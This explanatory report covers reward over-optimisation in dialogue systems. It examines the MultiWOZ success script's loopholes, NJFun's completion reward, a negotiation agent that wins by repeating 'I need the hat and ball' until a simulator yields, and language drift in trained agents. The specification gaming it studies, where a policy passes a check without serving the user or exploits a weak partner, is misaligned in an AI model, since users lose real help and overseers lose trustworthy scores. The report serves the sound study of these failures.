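# Reward over-optimisation in task-oriented dialogue: how policies trained on a success check learn narrow responses

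## How a booking assistant is trained and scored

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps a person complete a specific task, such as reserving a hotel room or buying a train ticket, through conversation. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, contrast it with an open-domain chat system, which talks about general topics and has no goal. Success at a specific task is also easy to check. If the user wanted a train and a booking reference, a short script can search the conversation for both, and the system can learn from the result as a reward. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trace the treatment of dialogue as a reinforcement-learning problem back to 1997. Reward over-optimisation occurs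 when training keeps raising the script's score while the conversations stop improving for the user, or get worse.

### A conversation and its parts

In an invented example, a tourist types that she needs a train from Cambridge to London on Thursday. The assistant replies that many trains run that day and asks when she wants to arrive. She says by 10:45. The assistant offers train TR4819 and asks whether to book it. She first asks how long the journey takes and exactly when the train arrives, and the assistant tells her that it takes 51 minutes and arrives at 09:51. She then asks for two tickets, and the assistant books them and gives her a reference number.

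The assistant searches a database with one row per train. The columns are called slots, and they include destination, day, arrival time, travel time and ticket price. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes informable slots, which the user can use to narrow the search, from requestable slots, which the user can ask about once the system has found something. The tourist constrains the destination, the day and the latest arrival time, and she requests the travel time and the exact arrival time. Arrival time is therefore both informable and requestable. The system keeps a running record of her constraints, called the dialogue state, and uses it to query the database.

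A neural network would need a great deal of data to learn every train number and clock time as a separate word. Developers therefore replace the database values in the training replies with placeholders, so an offer might read "[train_id] arrives at [value_time]". The network learns to write replies in this form, and the system then fills the placeholders with information from the dialogue state and the database, as *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021) describes. Placeholders also simplify scoring, because a script can check whether a reply contains a phone number by searching for one fixed string. However, they are less specific than the slots. In the replies printed in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019), the same placeholder stands for both the departure time and the arrival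 time.

The policy is the part of the system that decides what to say next. Formally, it is a function π(b, a), the probability of taking action a in dialogue state b. The kind of action depends on the system's design. In the four-part pipeline that Kwan and colleagues describe, one component interprets the user's sentence, another updates the dialogue state, the policy picks an abstract act such as "ask for the day", and a generator turns the act into a sentence. In an end-to-end system, a single network maps the conversation so far to a reply, and the actions are usually the words themselves. The policy picks each word from the whole vocabulary, so it can write almost anything, including replies that no human clerk would give.

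### The conversations in MultiWOZ

Much of the research on booking agents uses MultiWOZ (short for Multi-Domain Wizard-of-Oz), a collection of 10,438 written conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. Both roles were played by crowd workers, 1,249 in all. The tourist received a task in instalments, such as finding a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, then booking it for three people and five nights and getting the reference number. The clerk searched the database through a web form, and the entries in the form also served as a record of the dialogue state. Some tasks began with constraints that nothing in the database could meet, so the tourist had to change the request partway through.

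The conversations cover seven domains (restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospital and police), and 7,032 of them span at least two. Budzianowski and colleagues set aside 1,000 conversations for validation and 1,000 for testing, which leaves 8,438 for training. Some tourists and clerks stopped before completing the task, so the validation and test sets contain only fully successful conversations. Every conversation comes with a machine-readable list of the goal's constraints and requested slots, which the success check uses.

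### Imitation, then reinforcement

Training begins with imitation. The network receives a conversation up to the clerk's turn, the context c, and developers adjust its parameters θ to maximise the average log-probability of the clerk's actual reply x, log p(x | c), over the corpus. The result is the supervised model. Casanueva and colleagues point out that the recorded replies are not guaranteed to be the best ones, and that the training ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation.

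Reinforcement learning addresses the second point. The policy produces replies, some procedure scores the outcome, and an update makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. The imitation stage gives the policy a workable start. Without it, the policy would seldom complete a task, and Kwan and colleagues note that a policy with few successes to learn from improves slowly.

The policy also needs a user to talk to during training. Real users are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a user simulator, a program that plays the user. A common kind draws a random goal at the start, keeps a stack of things still to say or ask, and works through it by fixed rules. No simulator existed for MultiWOZ when Zhao and colleagues wanted to train on it in 2019, so they replayed recorded conversations instead. Their procedure draws a conversation from the training set, has the model write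 its own reply at every clerk turn, leaves the recorded context unchanged, and scores all the generated replies together. If the model asks an unexpected question, the next line is still what the tourist wrote to the human clerk. Casanueva and colleagues had already warned that a fixed corpus cannot show how a conversation would have ended under another policy.

In some systems, the policy chooses a latent action (a learned code for what to say) rather than individual words, and a separate decoder turns the code into a sentence. *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* describes two training stages for this design. Supervised training shapes both the policy and the decoder, and reinforcement learning then updates the policy while the decoder stays fixed.

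### One reward for every word

J(θ) is the average reward earned by a policy with parameters θ. A policy-gradient method moves θ a small step in the direction that increases J fastest. There are too many possible conversations to compute this direction exactly, so the method has to estimate it from sampled conversations, and a short derivation shows how.

The average reward is a sum over all dialogues d of the probability P(d) times the reward R(d). The gradient of P(d) equals P(d) times the gradient of log P(d), which gives

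∇J(θ) = E[ R(d) · ∇ log P(d) ],

where E stands for the average over dialogues that the policy produces. P(d) is itself a product, with one factor for each word that the policy chose and further factors for the user, which do not contain θ. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and the user's factors drop out:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Σⱼ R(d) · ∇ log p(wₜⱼ | earlier words of the reply, cₜ) ].

Here wₜⱼ is the j-th word of the system's reply at turn t, and cₜ is the context at that turn. The method samples a conversation, scores it, and makes every word the policy chose in it more probable, in proportion to the score.

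The factor R(d) is the same for every turn and word in a dialogue. If a dialogue earns 1 for passing the success check and 0 otherwise, then in a passing dialogue the greeting, the answer about the travel time and the reference number all receive a weight of 1. Common refinements change this little. Zhao and colleagues apply a discount γ of 0.99 on MultiWOZ, which reduces the weight of earlier steps. If each step is a turn, a reply six turns before the end keeps 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent, of its weight. Many implementations also subtract a baseline from the reward to make the estimate less noisy. With no discount (γ = 1) and a baseline of 0.6, every word has a weight of 0.4 in a passing dialogue and −0.6 in a failing one.

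Over many samples, training does separate the helpful words from the rest, because they appear more often in dialogues that pass. A conversation can easily run to hundreds of words, and Zhao and colleagues name the long gap between a word and its reward as a cause of slow and poor convergence. But the success check alone determines which words count as helpful. If an answer makes no difference to passing, training doesn't systematically make it more or less likely, however much the user wanted it. If another phrase in its place helps the dialogue pass, the answer becomes less likely.

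### What the success check looks for

Budzianowski and colleagues score task completion with two rates. The inform rate records whether the system offered a suitable entity, such as a hotel that meets the constraints. The success rate records whether it then, in their words, "answered all the requested attributes". The code behind the success rate can be a good deal narrower than that phrase. Versions of the evaluation script differ in detail, and one published version proceeds like this:

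1. It reads the goal of the conversation. From the requested slots it keeps only those on a fixed list of five: phone, address, postcode, reference number and ID. If the goal includes a booking, it adds the reference number.
2. It goes through the system's replies in order. Where a reply contains a placeholder for a name or an ID, the script queries the database with the constraints in the dialogue state and stores the matching entities as the system's offer.
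3. During the same pass it notes which of the five slots have had their placeholder in a reply.
4. For the inform check it queries the database again, now with the constraints from the goal. A domain passes if at least one stored entity is also in this second result. The dialogue passes if every domain does.
5. For the success check, which only a dialogue that has passed inform can reach, it compares the requested slots that it kept with the placeholders that it noted. Each one must have occurred somewhere.

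The tourist asked for the travel time and the arrival time, but the script drops both because neither is on the list of five. It adds the reference number because she wanted tickets. Her goal does not request a train number either, and for such goals the inform check passes even if the assistant never offers a train. An assistant that produced the placeholder for a reference number and told her nothing else about the journey would therefore earn the full reward.

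The list of five has different consequences in different domains:

| Domain | Slots the script searches for in the replies | Examples of slots it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Train | train number, reference number | arrival time, travel time, ticket price |
| Hotel | phone, address, postcode, reference number | price range, stars, parking, internet |
| Restaurant | phone, address, postcode, reference number | price range, area |
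| Attraction | phone, address, postcode | opening hours, area |

The problem is worst for trains, where only the reference number and the train number can earn any reward. A policy can therefore learn to give the train number when the user asks for the arrival time.

Other gaps are unrelated to the choice of slots. The script counts a placeholder in any reply, even before the user asks for it, and does not penalise unnecessary ones. In this version, the placeholder for a phone number does not specify the domain, so a hotel's number also satisfies a request for the restaurant's. An optional strict setting replaces the five slots with each domain's list of requestable slots. This closes the first gap, at least for the slots on those lists, but not the others.

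The check also fails some conversations in which the task was completed. The human clerk completed the task in every test-set conversation, yet Zhao and colleagues report that the human replies reach an inform rate of 90 per cent and a success rate of only 82.3 per cent, which means more than one conversation in six fails. Scores also vary with small differences in how researchers prepare the data and run the script. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) re-evaluated 13 systems and concluded that their published scores cannot be compared directly.

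None of this prevented researchers from using the success rate as a reward. It is automatic and fast, and in 2018 models still had plenty of room to improve. The best supervised model of Budzianowski and colleagues, which received the correct dialogue state at every turn, had an inform rate of 71.33 per cent and a success rate of 60.96 per cent.

### BLEU and perplexity

A policy can raise its success rate and lose its grasp of English on the way, so researchers usually report a measure of language next to it. BLEU compares the generated replies with the human ones:

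BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼.

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the generated replies that also occur in the corresponding human replies, p₂ is the same share for sequences of two words, and so on up to four. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it appears in the human reply. The factor B lowers the score when the generated text is shorter than the human text. The supervised model mentioned above has a BLEU of 18.9. Good replies can score low because a clerk can offer a booking in many ways and the corpus contains only one of them. For example, "Shall I reserve it?" and "Would you like me to make a booking?" are both acceptable but share almost no words. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes BLEU as poorly correlated with human judgement, and also criticises the success rate for overlooking replies that do not fit the context.

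Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p(w) over all words w in the test set's human replies, where p(w) is the probability the model assigns to w. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Zhao and colleagues measured a perplexity of 3.98 for the supervised baseline on MultiWOZ. When reinforcement learning moves the policy away from human language, the policy assigns lower probabilities to the human replies, so perplexity rises.

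Both measures can detect a policy that no longer produces fluent sentences, but a fluent reply to the wrong question is harder to detect with them. "The train number is TR4819" is good English whether the tourist asked for the number or the arrival time, and one wrong slot in a long conversation hardly changes an average over thousands of words. Such replies make the system less responsive, meaning that it less reliably answers what the user asks, including questions that the success check does not score. To measure responsiveness, somebody has to compare each reply with the question before it.

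### Over-optimisation

From here on, R is a policy's average measured reward, the quantity J that the policy gradient raises, and U is the true aim, how well the policy's conversations serve the people in them. No script computes U, so researchers estimate it from human ratings or from tests not used in training. Early in training, R and U tend to rise together, because a policy that has learned to offer a suitable hotel is more useful than one that has not. Over-optimisation is the part of training in which R keeps rising while U levels off or falls.

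A small calculation shows how the success check can bring this about. Suppose a user asks whether a hotel has parking, and her goal also requests the postcode. The policy has room for one of the two in its reply: it gives the postcode with probability p and answers the question with probability 1 − p. Suppose further that the postcode turns up in some other reply with probability s, independently of this one, and that the rest of the conversation is in order. The dialogue then passes with probability

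1 − (1 − p)(1 − s).

As p grows, the success rate rises at the rate 1 − s, while the chance that the user gets her answer falls at the rate 1. With s = 0.8, moving from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9 raises the policy's success rate from 82 to 98 per cent but cuts the share of users who learn about the parking from 90 to 10 per cent. These numbers are made up, and a real policy could put both facts into one reply. But in this example the gradient is positive for every s below 1, so training on the success reward alone will always favour the postcode.

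Specification gaming is the general term for such behaviour, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but misses the purpose. In a booking agent, it takes the form of a shortcut, a reply that passes the success check without doing what the user asked. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas over-optimisation describes a course of training, in which further training makes shortcuts more frequent and R rises as a result. A supervised model may produce an occasional shortcut by mistake, but this alone is not over-optimisation.

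The gap between R and U can come from a rule that is too coarse or from estimation error in a learned reward model. The MultiWOZ script applies a fixed rule consistently and without error, but the rule gives equal scores to dialogues of very unequal worth. Anyone can find this gap by reading the code, and more training data will not close it. Somebody has to change the rule, add another reward beside it, or limit how far the policy may move from the supervised model. A learned reward model is a second network that predicts a score, for instance from examples that people have rated. It may be accurate on replies like those in its training data but far too generous on unfamiliar ones, and a policy trained to get high scores will tend to move towards the replies that the model overrates. Further ratings of those replies can correct the model.

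## NJFun: a small policy trained on task completion with real users

Around 2000, four researchers at AT&T Labs trained a telephone system called NJFun on a yes-or-no measure of task completion, using calls from real people. NJFun helped callers find things to do in New Jersey, such as a winery near Lambertville that opens in the morning. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) gives the fullest account. Task completion rose after training, but callers' ratings hardly changed. NJFun is a useful comparison for later booking agents because its reward resembles their success reward, but its policy had far fewer ways to earn it.

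### Two kinds of choice

The database held 149 activities, indexed by type, town and time of day. NJFun asked for these three attributes in that order, at most twice each, and then searched. If it had no value for an attribute, it used a wildcard that matched any value.

Speech recognisers at the time made many mistakes. In one call, the recogniser turned a request for a historic site in Stanhope into a jumble of words that included "zoo", and NJFun asked whether the caller wanted to visit a zoo. The designers therefore had to decide at each point how far to trust the recogniser.

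One decision was who should take the initiative. "How may I help you?" lets the caller give all three attributes at once, but the recogniser then needs a grammar that covers a wide range of sentences. If NJFun asks only for the town, the recogniser can use a restricted grammar that covers little besides place names. In a mixed form, NJFun asks for one attribute but keeps the wide grammar, so the caller can add the others. The other decision was whether to confirm a value ("Did you say you are interested in Lambertville?") or move on.

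The policy learned only these two decisions, and the designers wrote all the prompts by hand (Singh, Kearns and colleagues, 2000, *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System*). The state of a call consisted of seven features, including the attribute under discussion, the recogniser's confidence and whether there had been trouble earlier. There were 62 possible states. The designers fixed the action in 20 of them, and the policy had two options in each of the other 42, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

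### Learning from 311 calls

The training callers were 54 AT&T employees from outside the project. Each read six task descriptions on web pages and phoned NJFun from the office. Whenever NJFun reached one of the 42 states, it picked between the two options at random, so the designers had to ensure that any sequence of prompts would make sense to a caller. This produced 311 complete dialogues, 156 with the open greeting and 155 with the directive one.

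The reward, called binary completion, was +1 if NJFun searched the database with exactly the three values in the task description, and −1 otherwise. The researchers knew which task each caller was attempting, so a program could compute the reward from the call log.

They then built a statistical model of the callers. To estimate P(s′ | s, a), the probability that option a in state s leads to state s′, they counted how often this had happened in the logs and divided by the number of times NJFun had taken a in s. The value of an option follows from the values of the states after it:

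Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and the maximum over the options a′ available there. The immediate reward r is zero until the end of the call. Q(s, a) is therefore the final reward that NJFun can expect if it takes a now and the best option at every later point. An algorithm updates the values repeatedly until they settle, and the learned policy takes the option with the higher Q in each state.

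NJFun compares two options in the same state, unlike the policy gradient described earlier, which gives every word of a passing dialogue the same credit. Because there were so few comparisons to make, 311 calls were enough to visit all but eight states at least ten times.

The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?" and switched to narrower questions when it had to ask again. It mainly confirmed values that the recogniser had returned with low confidence, although the threshold depended on the attribute and on how the call had gone so far.

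### What improved and what did not

In the test, 21 other employees did the same six tasks with the learned policy, producing 124 dialogues. The task completion rate rose from 52 per cent in training to 64 per cent with the learned policy. The p-value was 0.059, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 6 per cent of such experiments.

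Singh and colleagues also reported seven measures they had not used as the reward. If such measures fall while the reward R rises, that is a sign of over-optimisation.

Two of the seven measures come from the call logs. Weak completion gives partial credit. It is −1 if any value in the search is wrong, and otherwise the number of correct values. The speech recognition measure gives 1 for each correct value and 0.5 for each wildcard. If the task is to find winetasting near Lambertville in the morning, and NJFun searches for any activity anywhere in New Jersey in the morning, binary completion is −1, weak completion is 1 and the recognition score is 2. The other five measures are callers' ratings from a survey after each call.

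| Measure | Range | Training | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Weak completion | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
| Speech recognition | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Rating: good, so-so or bad | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Rating: easy to find the place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Rating: knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
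| Rating: NJFun understood | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Rating: would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Weak completion and speech recognition improved significantly, but both depend on the same three search values as the reward. They were therefore likely to rise with it and are weak evidence of whether callers were better off. The ratings are more independent, and none changed significantly, with three falling slightly and two rising slightly. *Automatic Optimization of Dialogue Management* (Litman, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) adds up the survey answers into a satisfaction score out of 20, which went from 13.38 to 13.29 (p = 0.86).

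The ratings did become less spread out, with test callers giving fewer very good and very bad ratings than training callers on all five questions. The researchers had no firm explanation. One possibility is that training callers heard a different random mix of prompts on each call, some of them much better than others, whereas test callers always had the same policy.

The change in completion also differed between early and late calls. On the last four tasks, completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent (p < 0.001). On the first two, it fell from 66 to 55 per cent, which was not significant. Singh and colleagues suggest that callers become experienced after two tasks and that the learned policy suits experienced callers slightly better. But everyone received the tasks in the same order, so the effect of experience can't be separated from the effect of the tasks themselves.

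### Binary against weak completion

Weak and binary completion give different incentives when a value is doubtful. Suppose NJFun has two correct values and a third that is correct with probability q. It can search with the third value or replace it with a wildcard. Under weak completion, keeping the value scores 3 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, an average of 4q − 1, while the wildcard always scores 2. Keeping the value is better only if q is above 0.75. Under binary completion, keeping the value scores 2q − 1 on average and the wildcard always scores −1, so keeping it is better whenever q is above 0.

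Weak completion is closer to what a caller would want here, because a wildcard gives the caller a longer list that still includes the right places, while a wrong town makes the list useless. The choice of measure made little practical difference in NJFun, because the policies computed for weak and binary completion were almost the same. The researchers deployed only the binary-completion policy.

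### Why the policy had little room for a shortcut

NJFun's policy chose among replies its designers had written, and none of these was a shortcut, so the worst it could do was ask a sensible question at a bad moment. Policies that generate their own words, such as the booking agents in later cases, don't have this protection.

The reward was also hard to earn without serving the caller. NJFun had to get all three values right, and it then read out what it found, so a completed task guaranteed that the caller heard every matching entry and no others. The MultiWOZ script described earlier can pass a dialogue in which the assistant ignores a question about the arrival time. This could rarely happen with NJFun because it did not support follow-up questions.

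Because NJFun was trained with real callers, its policy also could not learn to exploit the habits of a user simulator. Testing a policy with the same simulator it was trained on will not reveal such exploitation. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, calls this kind of test "essentially cheating" and notes that policies trained on a poor simulator can look good on it and fail on a better one. NJFun's callers mumbled, fell silent and named the town when asked for the time of day, both in training and in testing.

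The researchers computed the policy from a model of the training callers, and the model overestimated how well the policy would perform. It predicted an average reward of 0.534, which corresponds to a completion rate of about 77 per cent. In test calls with new callers, the average was 0.274, or 64 per cent. Chance differences between the two groups of callers may explain part of the gap. But an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimated value from trillions of candidates will also tend to pick one whose value the model overestimates, as can happen with a learned reward model.

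Binary completion ignores the length of a call, so a policy trained on it has no reason to avoid confirmations that don't change the outcome. Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, reviews earlier evidence that making users confirm every utterance lowers their satisfaction without necessarily raising completion. She argues that completion, satisfaction and effort are each inadequate as a reward on their own, because even a pleasant call is a failure if the user doesn't get the information. For ELVIS, a system that read out email over the telephone, she learned the reward function from a collection of dialogues with users. NJFun's reward was not learned this way, but its policy still skipped many confirmations when the recogniser was confident.

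### How far the evidence goes

The flat ratings are weak evidence that callers were no worse off, because an experiment with 21 test callers could easily have missed a real change. For willingness to use NJFun regularly, the published difference and p-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of very roughly −0.65 to +0.35 points on a five-point scale. The data are therefore consistent with either a half-point fall or a small rise.

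The comparison also covers only two policies, the random one and the learned one, so it can't show where, or whether, R and the true aim U would have diverged with further training. Nor does the gain in completion establish that learning beats a good human design, since the baseline was random. Singh and colleagues tried to address this by selecting the training calls that happened to match one of five standard policies. The learned policy did better than four of them, at p-values from 0.01 to 0.06, but each comparison used between 5 and 15 calls for the standard policy. The fifth, which always left the initiative to the caller and always confirmed, was not significantly worse than the learned policy.

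Litman, Singh and colleagues (2000) acknowledge in *NJFun* that their framework "has nothing to say about how to choose the reward measure". Measuring binary completion depended on the task descriptions, which a public telephone line would not have. Paek questions more broadly whether the simple rewards common in the field reflect how real users react to a system.

A later experiment used a stronger baseline and, as with NJFun, found an improvement in the task measure but not in user ratings. *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (Lemon, Georgila and Henderson, 2006) compared a learned policy with a hand-written one in a tourist information system, using 18 people and 180 dialogues. With the learned policy, the share of dialogues in which users believed they had found a match rose from 67.6 to 81.8 per cent (p < 0.03). User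 preference went from 2.75 to 2.67 out of 5, not a significant change.

The learned policy in this system sometimes skipped a slot that the hand-written policy would have required. Skipping helped when the recogniser kept failing on one slot. It did little harm because the database contained only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so at worst the user saw all six of one type. Lemon and colleagues warn that skipping slots would be more of a problem with a much larger database.

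## A negotiating agent that repeats five sentences

NJFun learned from real callers and chose among prompts that its designers had written. The negotiating agent in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) instead wrote its own replies word by word and practised on a user simulator. When Zhao and colleagues repeated this training two years later, the agent doubled its average reward but used only five different replies.

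### Dividing books, hats and balls

The task, DealOrNoDeal, has two players and a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points across the pool. At least one item is worth something to both players, so they can't both score 10. They exchange typed messages until one signals a deal, and then each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. A player's reward is the total value of the items they receive. Both players get zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

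One of Zhao and colleagues' test conversations had a pool of four books, one hat and one ball. To the agent, the hat was worth 7, the ball 3 and the books nothing. To the simulated user, the hat was worth 6, each book 1 and the ball nothing. Some possible outcomes are:

| Agent receives | User receives | Agent's reward | User's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and ball | Four books | 10 | 4 |
| Hat | Four books and ball | 7 | 4 |
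| Ball | Four books and hat | 3 | 10 |
| No deal | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Both want the hat, and most of the bargaining is about who gets it.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 such negotiations between crowd workers, and about 80 per cent of them ended in agreement. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) adapts the game for language models, in cooperative and strictly competitive versions.

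### Practising on a fixed partner

A supervised model trained on these negotiations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so a model that produces likely replies tends to accept.

They therefore continued with reinforcement learning. One copy of the supervised model became the agent and another played the user. They used the policy gradient described earlier, with a running average of past rewards as the baseline and a discount of 0.95.

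To keep the agent's English intact, the researchers never updated the simulator, because training both sides had made their messages diverge from human language. They also made one supervised update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement updates.

### From 109 replies to five

Zhao and colleagues used the same four-to-one schedule and a simulator trained only by imitation. They compared this word-by-word agent with a latent-action agent, which received no supervised updates during this stage. They measured reward and perplexity, and counted the distinct replies each agent used across all the test scenarios.

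| Agent | Reward | Agreement | Distinct replies | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, supervised | 3.75 | 59% | 109 | 5.23 |
| Word by word, after reinforcement | 7.61 | 86% | 5 | 8.23 |
| Latent actions, supervised | 2.65 | 41% | 58 | 5.35 |
| Latent actions, after reinforcement | 7.27 | 87% | 202 | 6.14 |

The word-by-word agent made more deals, and its deals were worth more on average. A failed negotiation earns nothing, so dividing the average reward by the agreement rate gives the average value of a completed deal, which rose from about 6.4 to 8.8 points.

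Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to a loophole: the agent could get the hat and the ball by repeating its demand until the simulator agreed. In the conversation from the table of outcomes, the simulator opened by offering the hat and two books. The agent replied, "I need the hat and ball." The simulator refused and offered the hat and one book, and the agent repeated its sentence. The simulator then said it had to have the hat. The agent repeated the sentence once more, and the simulator agreed.

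The agent got 10 points and the simulator 4. This deal was better for the simulator than either of its own offers, which would have left it with 2 and 3 points, so it was negotiating poorly even before it gave in to the agent. In another printed conversation, the items had the same values for both sides, and the simulator immediately accepted the agent's request for items worth 8 of the 10 points.

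The agent can't have demanded the hats and balls every time, though. If the three kinds of item are equally valuable on average, all the hats and balls are worth about 6.7 points, well below the 8.8 that the agent earned per deal. It probably used its own values to choose among a few stock demands. The conversation with the hat and the ball shows that it could ignore the other side's answers and still win.

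### Why people are harder to wear down

The simulator learned to imitate negotiations that mostly ended in agreement. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) argues that an agent trained against such a partner never learns the value of compromise, because it already earns a high reward without conceding anything. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021) describes supervised negotiators as passive and those trained with reinforcement learning against a fixed partner as aggressive.

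Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can settle now for 6 points or demand all 10 up to five times. If a simulator never walks away and gives in to each demand with probability 0.4, it will give in within five demands 92 per cent of the time, so insisting earns 9.2 points on average. A person might give in with probability 0.2 each time and walk away with probability 0.3. Insisting then earns only 3.9 points on average, so the agent should settle, but it can't learn this if it has trained only with the simulator.

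Lewis and colleagues tested their agents on people, who believed they were negotiating with other people. Two of the agents also planned ahead by drafting several replies, simulating how the conversation would continue after each, and sending the one with the highest expected reward.

| Agent | Reward with simulator | Reward with people | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
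| Reinforcement | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning added 1.7 points with the simulator and lost 0.4 with people. If the true aim U is to negotiate well with people, this is over-optimisation as defined earlier, although the drop is small. Lewis and colleagues write that their reinforcement-trained agents outperform the supervised ones in negotiations with humans. This is true of completed deals, which were worth 6.4 points on average instead of 6.2, and 8.0 with planning, but not when failed negotiations count as zero.

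Lewis and colleagues found that agents that were trained for reward or planned for it tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked better on the simulator than on humans, who often preferred scoring no points to giving in to a stubborn opponent.

According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), simulators built on large language models may agree with the agent's mistakes, and a policy can learn responses that the simulator approves instead of completing the task. The paper proposes training the simulator too, so that it behaves more like real users.

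### What a count of replies can detect

The reward depends only on the final division of items in one negotiation. A stock sentence that wins the hat and the ball earns the same reward as a careful exchange of offers that wins them. Averaging the reward over all the test scenarios doesn't show whether the agent said the same thing in each. Counting distinct replies compares the agent's behaviour across conversations without human raters or a better simulator. The items, the values and the other side's offers keep changing, so a fall from 109 distinct replies to 5 is hard to explain unless the agent has stopped responding to many of these changes.

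A high count of distinct replies is weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues also trained a latent-action model whose codes are continuous numbers. After supervised training alone, it produced 176 distinct replies, more than the ordinary supervised model, but they were of little use in a negotiation. Its reward was only 2.71, and its perplexity was about 110,000, which means it assigned human replies extremely low probability.

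Two wordings of the same demand also count as different replies, which matters for the latent-action agent's total of 202. Zhao and colleagues report that this agent used several strategies, such as asking about preferences and making different offers. Yet in both conversations they print, it asks for a set of items, receives a counter-offer, and asks for the same items in new words, after which the simulator agrees. That is close to what the word-by-word agent did, with better phrasing. The higher count shows that the agent kept more of its language, but it doesn't show that the agent would do better with people, because these results all come from the simulator.

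A low count of distinct responses is not always a fault. NJFun was designed with a small fixed set of prompts. The change in the count during training is more informative than the count itself, but somebody still has to read the conversations to find out what caused the change.

### When agents leave human language

Lewis and colleagues froze the simulator to prevent what researchers now call language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes language drift as a slow loss of the syntactic and semantic properties of language in agents trained only to complete a task.

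Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the effect with a translation game. One network translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the probability the second network assigns to the correct German sentence, so the English can change freely as long as the second network can use it. Training raised the German BLEU score from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38.

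Adding a reward for fluent English, scored by a language model trained on image captions, repaired much of the damage. English BLEU recovered to 25.05, and German BLEU rose further, to 27.66. However, fluency doesn't guarantee the right meaning, because two networks could learn to use a fluent sentence about democracy to mean "two elephants and a lion". Lee and colleagues therefore added a reward for English that matched a picture of the scene, which raised English BLEU to 26.24.

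In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the language stops being grammatical. One of their agents, trained without a KL penalty, described a picture as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. In semantic drift, words stop matching what they describe, as when an agent writes "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is correct English and true, but the agents have attached a private meaning to it.

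One study of pragmatic drift used a game where a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written, so its English was always sound. When the speaker trained with a program acting as listener, and both could also adjust how they processed the pictures, the program picked correctly 96 per cent of the time and human listeners 88 per cent. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The program still picked the right one, while a person could only guess.

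"I need the hat and ball" is grammatical and its words have their usual meanings, so it doesn't fit any of these categories well. The rise in perplexity from 5.23 to 8.23 may therefore have little to do with bad English, because an agent that puts most of its probability on a few sentences has less left for everything else that people write. Lewis and colleagues similarly suggest that the rise in their own agents' perplexity, from 5.47 to 5.86, may reflect different strategic choices about what to say. Their agent with reinforcement and planning also had a habit closer to pragmatic drift. It sometimes opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human negotiations, such openings usually came just before the end, so the agent may have learned to use them to get offers accepted.

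Drift has also appeared in recent language models that reason in writing before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that when only the final answer earns a reward, training sets no upper limit on how far the text can move from human language, whereas supervised training does. The proof does not show that drift must happen. In their experiments on school mathematics, the reasoning of two small models was harder for other models to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. A third model showed almost no difference. It could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving its answer.

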